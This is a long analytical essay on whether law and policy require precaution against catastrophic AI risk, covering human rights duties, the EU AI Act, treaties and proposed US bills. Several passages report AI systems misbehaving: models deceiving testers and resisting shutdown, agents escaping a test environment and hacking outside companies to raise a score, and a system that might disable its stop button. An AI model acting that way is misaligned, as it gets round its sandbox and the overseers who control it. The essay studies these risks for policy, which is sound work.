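They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. That figure seems to come from a different survey, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

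Courts have wanted to know why experts are worried, not just that a survey found they are. In a 2001 dispute over a ban on asbestos, World Trade Organization judges confirmed that governments may rely on a minority of qualified scientists, but the hormones case shows that those scientists need studies of the actual risk. Disagreement among experts therefore does not by itself amount to "plausible indications" of danger, which have to come from the worried experts' reasons.

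A claimant who relied on the argument about instrumental convergence could probably meet the conditions that Germany's constitutional court set in the collider case, which the collider's opponent could not. Researchers have published and debated the argument for years, and it does not contradict established science. In experiments, some existing models have deceived their testers or interfered with attempts to shut them down. This supports one step in the argument, much as the rat study did in *Pfizer*. But it takes further reasoning to get from a disobedient system to one that nobody can stop, and from there to human extinction.

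Other parts of the argument are weaker. Druzin and colleagues describe an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. They admit that the improvement might slow down and stop, but say that an explosion "cannot be prudently ruled out". The same is true of almost any possibility, and courts have repeatedly refused to count this kind of remaining doubt as evidence of a risk.

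A government can have a duty to guard against loss of control of AI even if it doesn't believe AI could cause extinction. If loss of control could plausibly kill thousands of people, the harm is serious enough to trigger that duty, and many of the measures against it would be the same as those against extinction.

### Foreseeable threats to life

Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights law partly because it has committees and courts that can hear complaints. Human rights law also doesn't require a link to the environment, since a state may have to protect people's lives from a company, a disease or a landslide.

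Under General comment No. 36, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies. They can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. They must also control activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. A government that hosts an AI company could therefore owe a duty to foreigners as well as to its own citizens.

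The UN Human Rights Committee has long applied the right to life to technologies that could kill on a vast scale. In a 1984 comment, reproduced in *General Comments and Recommendations*, it counted the design, manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life". Its current comment calls on states to destroy their stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear powers have kept theirs, which suggests that the Committee has little influence over a technology that governments consider vital.

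The current comment mentions the precautionary approach only in a paragraph on the environment, where states should "pay due regard" to it. A United Nations record shows that one member, Mr Politi, proposed replacing the draft's "take due note of" with "have due regard for". The final wording is a little stronger than the draft, but it still only calls for states to consider precaution. A claimant in a case about AI would have to rely on the general rule about reasonably foreseeable threats.

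Governments have publicly acknowledged the threat, which makes it harder for them to argue in court that it was unforeseeable. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

But the Committee has been cautious about distant threats. In *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent, since the Committee considered the complaint. They do not mention that the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from an AI system that does not yet exist.

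The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between threats to particular people and dangerous activities. When a criminal threatens someone, the police must step in only if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. When an activity such as running a reservoir or a rubbish tip could endanger people nearby, the state must regulate it from the start. AI development fits the second rule better, so Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on cases about dangerous activities.

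In most of these cases, nobody seriously doubted that the danger existed. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities about the gas. In *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), a mudslide struck a town with a history of mudslides. In both cases, the authorities knew what kind of disaster to expect but not when it would happen.

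The court came closer to real precaution in *Tătar v Romania* (2009), about a gold mine that used cyanide. It cited the precautionary principle and held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public, although the claimants, a father and son, had not proved that the mine had worsened the son's asthma. In 1997, however, the court had ruled against Swiss residents who objected to a new licence for a nuclear power station, because they had not shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

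These cases support a duty to investigate the dangers of AI and supervise the companies that develop it. A claimant would have more trouble persuading a court that a government had violated the right to life by failing to prevent a disaster whose possibility experts still dispute.

### What a duty of care would require

If such a duty exists, its content is fairly predictable, because courts have already described it for other dangerous activities. A government would have to:

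- assess the risks of advanced AI and keep the assessment up to date;
- regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the work;
- make developers take practical measures to protect people;
- exchange information with other governments and work with them on reducing the risks;
- investigate deaths and serious incidents, hold those responsible to account and give victims a remedy.

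Most of this describes how states already regulate nuclear plants and aircraft, and it does not amount to a ban. Under General comment No. 36, states have to take only reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens", and the European court lets governments choose their means. A government that licensed developers, had their systems tested and stopped the ones that looked dangerous could fulfil its duty even if a disaster followed.

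The right to life can also count against a ban. In a 2021 recommendation, UNESCO encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect lives, and a government that banned AI would give up whatever lives the technology could save. A duty of care would require a ban only if no milder measure could protect people adequately.

In places, Druzin and colleagues ask for more than this. They say governments should not let AI products onto the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. This is the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle. They admit that shifting the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift it in *Pulp Mills*. Their rule, which resembles wording in the World Charter for Nature, does not follow from a duty to take reasonable care.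 Taken literally, it would keep most AI products off the market.

The duty would be hard to enforce in the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so a claimant would have to complain that a government had failed to regulate. The United States is a party to the Covenant but does not allow individuals to take complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither country belongs to the European court's system. The Committee can criticise American policy in its periodic reviews but cannot order the government to change it.

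Europeans can sue their governments for failing to protect them, but they usually have to show that the failure affects them personally. In a 2024 climate case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of four elderly women on this ground. It heard their association's complaint, however, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. An association might be able to bring a similar case about AI, but it would have to sue well before any catastrophe, on evidence that the government would certainly dispute.

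### The AI Act

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that most governments have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the Act's duties and added two bans.

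| Rules | Examples | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Social scoring; some forms of harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Technical documentation; risk assessment for the most capable models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Added bans | AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
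| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, policing, critical infrastructure | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

When the European Commission proposed the rules for high-risk systems in 2021, it said they targeted systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so in the near future. In environmental law terms, this is closer to prevention than to precaution. But the rules do place the burden of proof on the provider, who must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it.

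The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are more precautionary. A model is presumed to carry *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, even without evidence that it is dangerous. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

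Druzin and colleagues write that the Act "does not directly confront the fundamental risk of human extinction". This is literally true, since no article of the Act names extinction, but it is misleading about what developers have to assess. The Act's preamble lists unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks. Their paper also does not discuss the Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, which explains how companies can meet their duties.

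Every company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must assess four specified risks. Three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of this loss of control, which is almost exactly the danger Druzin and colleagues describe. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code recognises the precautionary principle by name, particularly for systemic risks that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully.

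Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the promise, although the company must justify those criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way. The European Union states in the Digital Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect", so a company that follows one is not legally presumed to have complied.

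The Act also excludes military AI and, in general, research and testing before a model reaches the market. The second exclusion leaves a serious gap for companies that have not signed the code, because a model could escape control inside the company that built it. Signatories agree to assess risks during development as well.

### What the postponement changed

The Digital Omnibus did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which are the duties most relevant to extinction. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, and the National Law Review warns companies not to treat them as a broad pause.

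The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs. It did not cite scientific uncertainty, so the delay is compatible with the weak version of the principle.

One rule relevant to loss of control has been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Druzin and colleagues doubt that this would work against a very advanced system, which might disable the button. The rule should still help with less capable systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.

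The delay will also let more high-risk systems avoid the rules after the new deadlines pass. If a company puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the system's deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in other ways. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

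If someone sued an EU member state for failing to protect people from AI, the government could point to the Act, the code and the AI Office as evidence of reasonable care. The claimant would then have to show that these measures were inadequate, and that case would be much harder to win than one against a government that had done nothing.

### Treaties and UN institutions

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can join it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the treaty does not specifically address existential risk, but Article 16(4) comes close to requiring a form of precaution. Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of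 law.

A government can satisfy this article by considering a ban and deciding against it. The treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it gives governments some choice in how they apply its principles to private companies. No court enforces it. It is mainly useful to the argument about extinction as evidence that states regard a moratorium on some uses of AI as a legitimate option.

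In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel will summarise the evidence on the risks and benefits of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. The resolution imposes no duty of precaution. But if the panel reports that loss of control is a realistic danger, governments will find it much harder to argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen it.

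## Arguments for and against precaution in developing advanced AI

Existing law leaves governments much choice about advanced AI, so the debate is mostly about policy. In November 2026, the heads of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for limits on their own industry, though neither wants AI development to stop. Opponents of precaution argue that limits could lead to deaths, concentrate power or leave the technology to less careful rivals.

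### The case for showing safety first

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for strong precaution is:

1. People could lose control of an advanced AI system in a way that nobody could reverse.
2. The chance of this is uncertain but too high to ignore.
3. By the time anyone has proof, it may be too late to act.
4. Developers know more about the danger than anyone else, and they profit from going ahead.
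5. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is safe enough before they build or release it.

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI, the median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents were probably guessing.

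In a forecasting tournament the year before, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both exercises predate the AI systems of 2026.

Experts agree more about what developers should do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to jointly halt work when tests reveal a danger, cites a survey of 51 experts. Of these, 93% thought developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" in a model, though they could still disagree widely about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

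The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that even a small chance of catastrophe can be too high to ignore, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard for the highest acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. The same chance of AI killing everyone would still amount to about 800 expected deaths, and the superforecasters' estimate of that chance is 38,000 times higher.

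Price was answering a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, whose editors had dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". He does not claim to know that AI is dangerous. He argues that the editors could not have known it was safe, and that anyone who wants to set such a danger aside needs a much better case than someone who wants to investigate it. (Price was not neutral, since he had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in AI development.)

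He seems right about what deserves attention, but by Bradford Hill's reasoning a ban needs stronger evidence than research or inspections do.

The fourth premise has become easier to defend because many developers now accept it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI an intellect "we don't fully understand" and asks for stronger safeguards and international coordination. His statement is partly against his own interest, like the warning about mirror life from scientists who had worked towards it. The *Nature* editors suspected that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. That suspicion fits companies that resist regulation better than companies that ask for it, though regulation can also protect established firms from new competitors.

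The conclusion is hard to apply even if all four premises are true. Nobody has an agreed test, of the kind drug regulators use, for the safety of an AI system more capable than the people testing it. Until someone develops one, a strict duty to prove safety would in effect ban such systems, even if its supporters did not intend that.

### How speculative the danger is

In 2023 a *Washington Post* article called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". European Union courts use almost the same words for dangers that do not justify precaution. The description was debatable then and is harder to defend after the events of 2026.

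On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

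The July incident resembles the first part of the argument about instrumental convergence. The agents' goal of getting a good test score was harmless, but they broke out of confinement because that helped them reach it. OpenAI was still able to pause its training, so the later steps in the argument remain untested.

This evidence is probably enough to justify tests, inspections and temporary halts. It is weaker support for a permanent ban, because the argument for a ban depends much more on the untested steps.

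### Regulating the technology or its uses

Critics of precaution often say that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. An IBM representative made this argument to the US Congress, citing credit decisions and the screening of job applicants as examples of uses to regulate. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin call that approach short-sighted. They want oversight to begin with a system's design and continue through training, testing and release, and they suggest requiring a licence before a company develops a new system.

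Their main reason is that controlling how a model is used comes too late. Developers are regularly surprised by what their models can do. Once a model is public, anyone can copy it, and one popular language model had 38 million downloads in one month. People who copy a model may also be able to remove its safeguards. Meta spent an estimated $5 million training a model that refused to help people obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the safeguards for about $200, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice.

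Mistakes can also happen during training, before anyone uses the model. In one OpenAI experiment, a coding mistake reversed the model's goal, so it learned to write the text that people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. The model's text was obscene but did no harm. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident, because the same mistake in a more capable system might be impossible to fix afterwards.

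The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precautionary frameworks were a response to older "big data" systems and do not suit generative models such as those behind chatbots. It argues that rules for specific applications would probably manage the risks better than one general framework. This argument has some merit, because a regulator of medical AI can count the tumours that a system misses, whereas a regulator of a general-purpose model has to guess what people will ask it to do.

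The better approach depends on where the harm arises. Discrimination in hiring happens when an employer uses a system, and a rule for employers can address it. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, when there was no customer and no application to regulate. But Arbel and colleagues also suggest requiring approval whenever a company applies AI in a new context, which would require officials to review a vast number of ordinary uses. Rules for particular uses seem better in those cases. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches.

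Another alternative is to make society better able to withstand harm from AI. In November 2026, researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that this resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower than models improve. Secure software, disease surveillance and backup systems for power grids also help against human attackers and natural disasters, so the money spent on them is not wasted if fears about AI prove mistaken.

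Resilience avoids the problem of estimating probabilities, and few supporters of precaution would object to it, but there is disagreement about whether it is enough. Defences take time to build, and after the July breach Altman said OpenAI might have to slow development to give "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities. If models improve faster than hospitals and banks can replace their software, the need to build resilience is itself a reason to slow down. Resilience also does little against a system that can find ways around the defences people planned.

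### What a slower pace would cost

In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that precaution would hold back useful AI, and that governments should encourage innovation and deal with specific harms. They assumed that the risks of most innovations are modest and reversible. This is a fair description of most software, but it leaves out the possibility that worries people most, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.

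The potential benefits have grown along with the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, slower development that delayed this by one year would, by a rough calculation, result in 15 million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. That is less than a twentieth of the risk if the chance of extinction is 5%, as the median researcher thought, but half of it if the chance is 0.38%.

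Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. But a delay that does not make AI safer loses 15 million lives without any benefit, so the value of a slowdown depends on the safety work people do during it.

Arbel and colleagues offer four replies to the objection about lost benefits. They argue, among other things, that regulation need not mean a ban and that many benefits bring harms with them, since AI may raise economic output by putting people out of work. They are right about regulation, but a cure for cancer has no such built-in harm.

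Another reply relies on maximin. Human existence is already very valuable, and people will keep innovating without highly capable AI, so avoiding extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains. This argument is persuasive for people who are doing reasonably well, but less so for someone with a fatal disease, who has no acceptable minimum to fall back on.

Arbel and colleagues also point out that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, if people needed AI to stop an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic. Critics can answer that nobody could build the necessary system in time. Arbel and colleagues accept this possibility but think a small gain in readiness cannot justify having no rules.

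Finally, advocates of precaution reply that people have a moral duty to choose the safer path, especially since future generations can always speed up later. This is the argument for keeping options open, but it does not help patients who would survive only if a cure came sooner.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to framing the choice as whether or not to build AI. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold back the ones that look dangerous, and that people wrongly imagine it as fixed, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice". This is a good criticism of simple decision tables, which have one column for a safe technology and one for a disastrous one. His own position therefore depends on whether careful development is possible in a competitive industry. He believes it is, and says Anthropic would stop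 if it came to believe otherwise.

### Who would hold the power

A licensing system lets officials decide who may build the most capable AI. They might refuse a licence for political reasons, or set requirements that only the richest companies can meet. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

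Lawmakers can reduce these dangers. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have imposed lighter duties on smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

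Leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power, because a few companies then decide how much risk everyone else runs. In the United States, officials might still take part in that decision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a proposed licensing law as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. A written law would at least give companies and the public a standard to hold officials to.

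Limits on releasing models are harder to defend against this objection. Arbel and colleagues want regulators to be cautious about letting developers release a model for anyone to download, because developers cannot recall it. If such releases stopped, independent researchers and small companies would have to rely on whatever access the large developers chose to sell them. This loss of independence is a drawback of precaution even when officials are honest.

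### Eight proposals compared

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, but no major developer paused training.

The institute's statement of October 2025 was shorter and stricter. Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed its call for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces the two conditions for ending the ban: broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

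More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were worried about *automated AI research*, in which AI systems work on improving AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if people decided they needed one, but they did not ask for a pause.

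The two companies' leaders went further on 30 November. Amodei's plan for legislation covers *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists its main parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only when they can show they have enough safeguards.

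Members of the US Congress had proposed three bills by early December, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

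| Proposal | Trigger | Remedy | Burden of proof | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training a model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time | A pause of at least six months, imposed by governments if necessary | Developers, under shared rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Time; no test for ending the pause |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Prohibition | Whoever wants to build it | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
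| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | None | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Not addressed | Nothing to lift |
| Amodei's plan | Training a new frontier model or using it internally | Assessments, tests and a waiting period; government may block | Companies supply evidence; government must find an unacceptable risk | The end of the waiting period; for a blocked model, presumably a lower risk |
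| Altman and Brockman's limits | Reaching an agreed level of capability | No going further without enough safeguards | Developers | Proof of safeguards; limits also loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | A licence | Developers | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A model that looks dangerous after evaluation | Government may block it; no binding federal safety standards | Mostly the government | Presumably, evidence that the danger has gone |
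| SAFE AI Act, draft | A dangerous model, or capabilities that grow too fast | Government may block models or limit growth; evaluators inside companies | Shared | Presumably, evidence that the danger has gone |

"Pacing the Frontier" is the weakest of these proposals because it restricts nothing. It still matters because a government with no way to slow AI development cannot take that precaution, however strong the evidence becomes. The FRONTIER Act fits the version of the precautionary principle in which uncertainty permits action. Amodei's plan fits the next stronger version because it would make some precautions compulsory for every frontier model.

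A power to block AI models resembles EU law on ordinary products, while a licensing requirement resembles EU law on pesticides. A regulator with a power to block has to find a danger, so a model with inconclusive test results can go ahead, whereas under a licensing law the same results should keep it off the market. How strict the MONITOR Act would be in practice therefore depends on what evidence the regulator accepts as enough for approval.

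Another weakness of requiring approval before release is that it may come too late. A company's employees can use a powerful model internally for months before the company sells it, and the July escape happened during a test. Amodei's plan would let the government block training and internal use as well.

Altman and Brockman's proposal sounds stricter than Amodei's because it would put the burden of proof on developers. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not specify a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts text better may be more dangerous, but the score does not show whether the model is deceiving its developers. Their first limit would also depend on whether people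 can still monitor what models do, which is more closely related to the danger but much harder to express as a number.

The 2025 statement is a prohibitory version of the principle. Under it, a ban on superintelligence could be lifted only with "broad" agreement among scientists that it is safe, so one or two doubters could not keep the ban in place. Lifting the ban also requires public support, which is an unusual condition for a precautionary measure because evidence alone cannot meet it. Even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse, perhaps because people did not want to live alongside it. Supporters see this as a matter of democratic consent, but it means the statement is about more than scientific uncertainty.

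The six-month limit now looks like the pause letter's weakest feature. A fixed pause ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, while developers who halt only when tests show a danger have a reason to restart once they have fixed it. In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI laws also chose a condition over a fixed period. They asked companies to agree on a slower pace until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. It would be hard to tell when that had happened, since nobody measures the two on the same scale.

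### When one country slows down alone

All the American bills face the old objection that other countries might not follow. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that attempts to give up advanced AI would fail because rivals would continue developing it, and that the government should instead support research on making AI safe.

Companies have the same problem among themselves, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by carrying on whatever the others do. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that companies and countries are under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Companies have still made small delays. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage,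 and Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and safety. A national law could remove the dilemma for companies in one country by binding them all, but the government would then face the same dilemma with other governments.

Whether one country's precautions lower global risk depends on a few assumptions, which a hypothetical example can separate. Suppose the first country to build a very powerful AI system determines what happens. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the leading country gets there first while working at full speed, and 15% if its less careful rival gets there first. The rival currently has a 20% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. The leading country then adopts precautions that slow it down.

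| What the precautions do | Rival's risk if first | Rival's chance of being first | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the leader's own risk to 4% | 15% | Rises from 20% to 40% | 11% | 8.4% |
| Cut the leader's own risk only to 9% | 15% | Rises from 20% to 40% | 11% | 11.4% |
| Cut the leader's own risk to 4% | 15% | Rises from 20% to 80% | 11% | 12.8% |
| Cut the leader's own risk to 4% | 10% | Rises from 20% to 80% | 10% | 8.8% |

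Effective precautions lower the overall risk even though they double the rival's chance of winning. Precautions raise the risk if they achieve little or make a careless rival almost certain to win. In the last row, the rival is no more dangerous than the leader was at full speed, so precautions cannot raise the risk of catastrophe, however often the rival wins. People who expect a rival to misuse AI, for example to dominate other countries, would add that danger to the rival's figure. Much of the disagreement about China is about how large that figure is.

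The example also assumes that only the first system matters. Each country that builds such a system may instead add its own chance of an accident, as each laboratory that works on dangerous viruses does. One country's precautions would then reduce the total risk unless they made others speed up. Being first matters more if the first system can protect people from later ones. Amodei thinks well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which is one of his reasons for not wanting to stop.

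The rival's speed may depend on the leader. If the rival's companies copy the leader's models or need its chips, they will also slow down when the leader does, or at least find it hard to take the lead. Stanton quotes Amodei's proposal to combine regulation at home with export controls on chips, better protection for models and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures would keep the rival's chance of winning low while the leader takes more care. They could also make the rival less willing to co-operate on safety, a drawback that the table does not include.

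Arbel and colleagues argue that the United States should not wait for an international agreement, because it leads the field and a domestic law would show other governments that it is serious. They also noted that China and the European Union had, at the time, done more than the United States to regulate AI. A country that regulates its own companies therefore does not necessarily lose ground to unregulated rivals.

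A country with a six-month lead can spend two months on safety tests and still be ahead. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one, and Anthropic already waits 14 days. But if three successive models each have to wait 90 days, the country loses about nine months, and a rival that does not wait could overtake it before the third is ready. A country that wants to slow down for longer than its lead needs its rivals to slow down too, and a way to check that they have.
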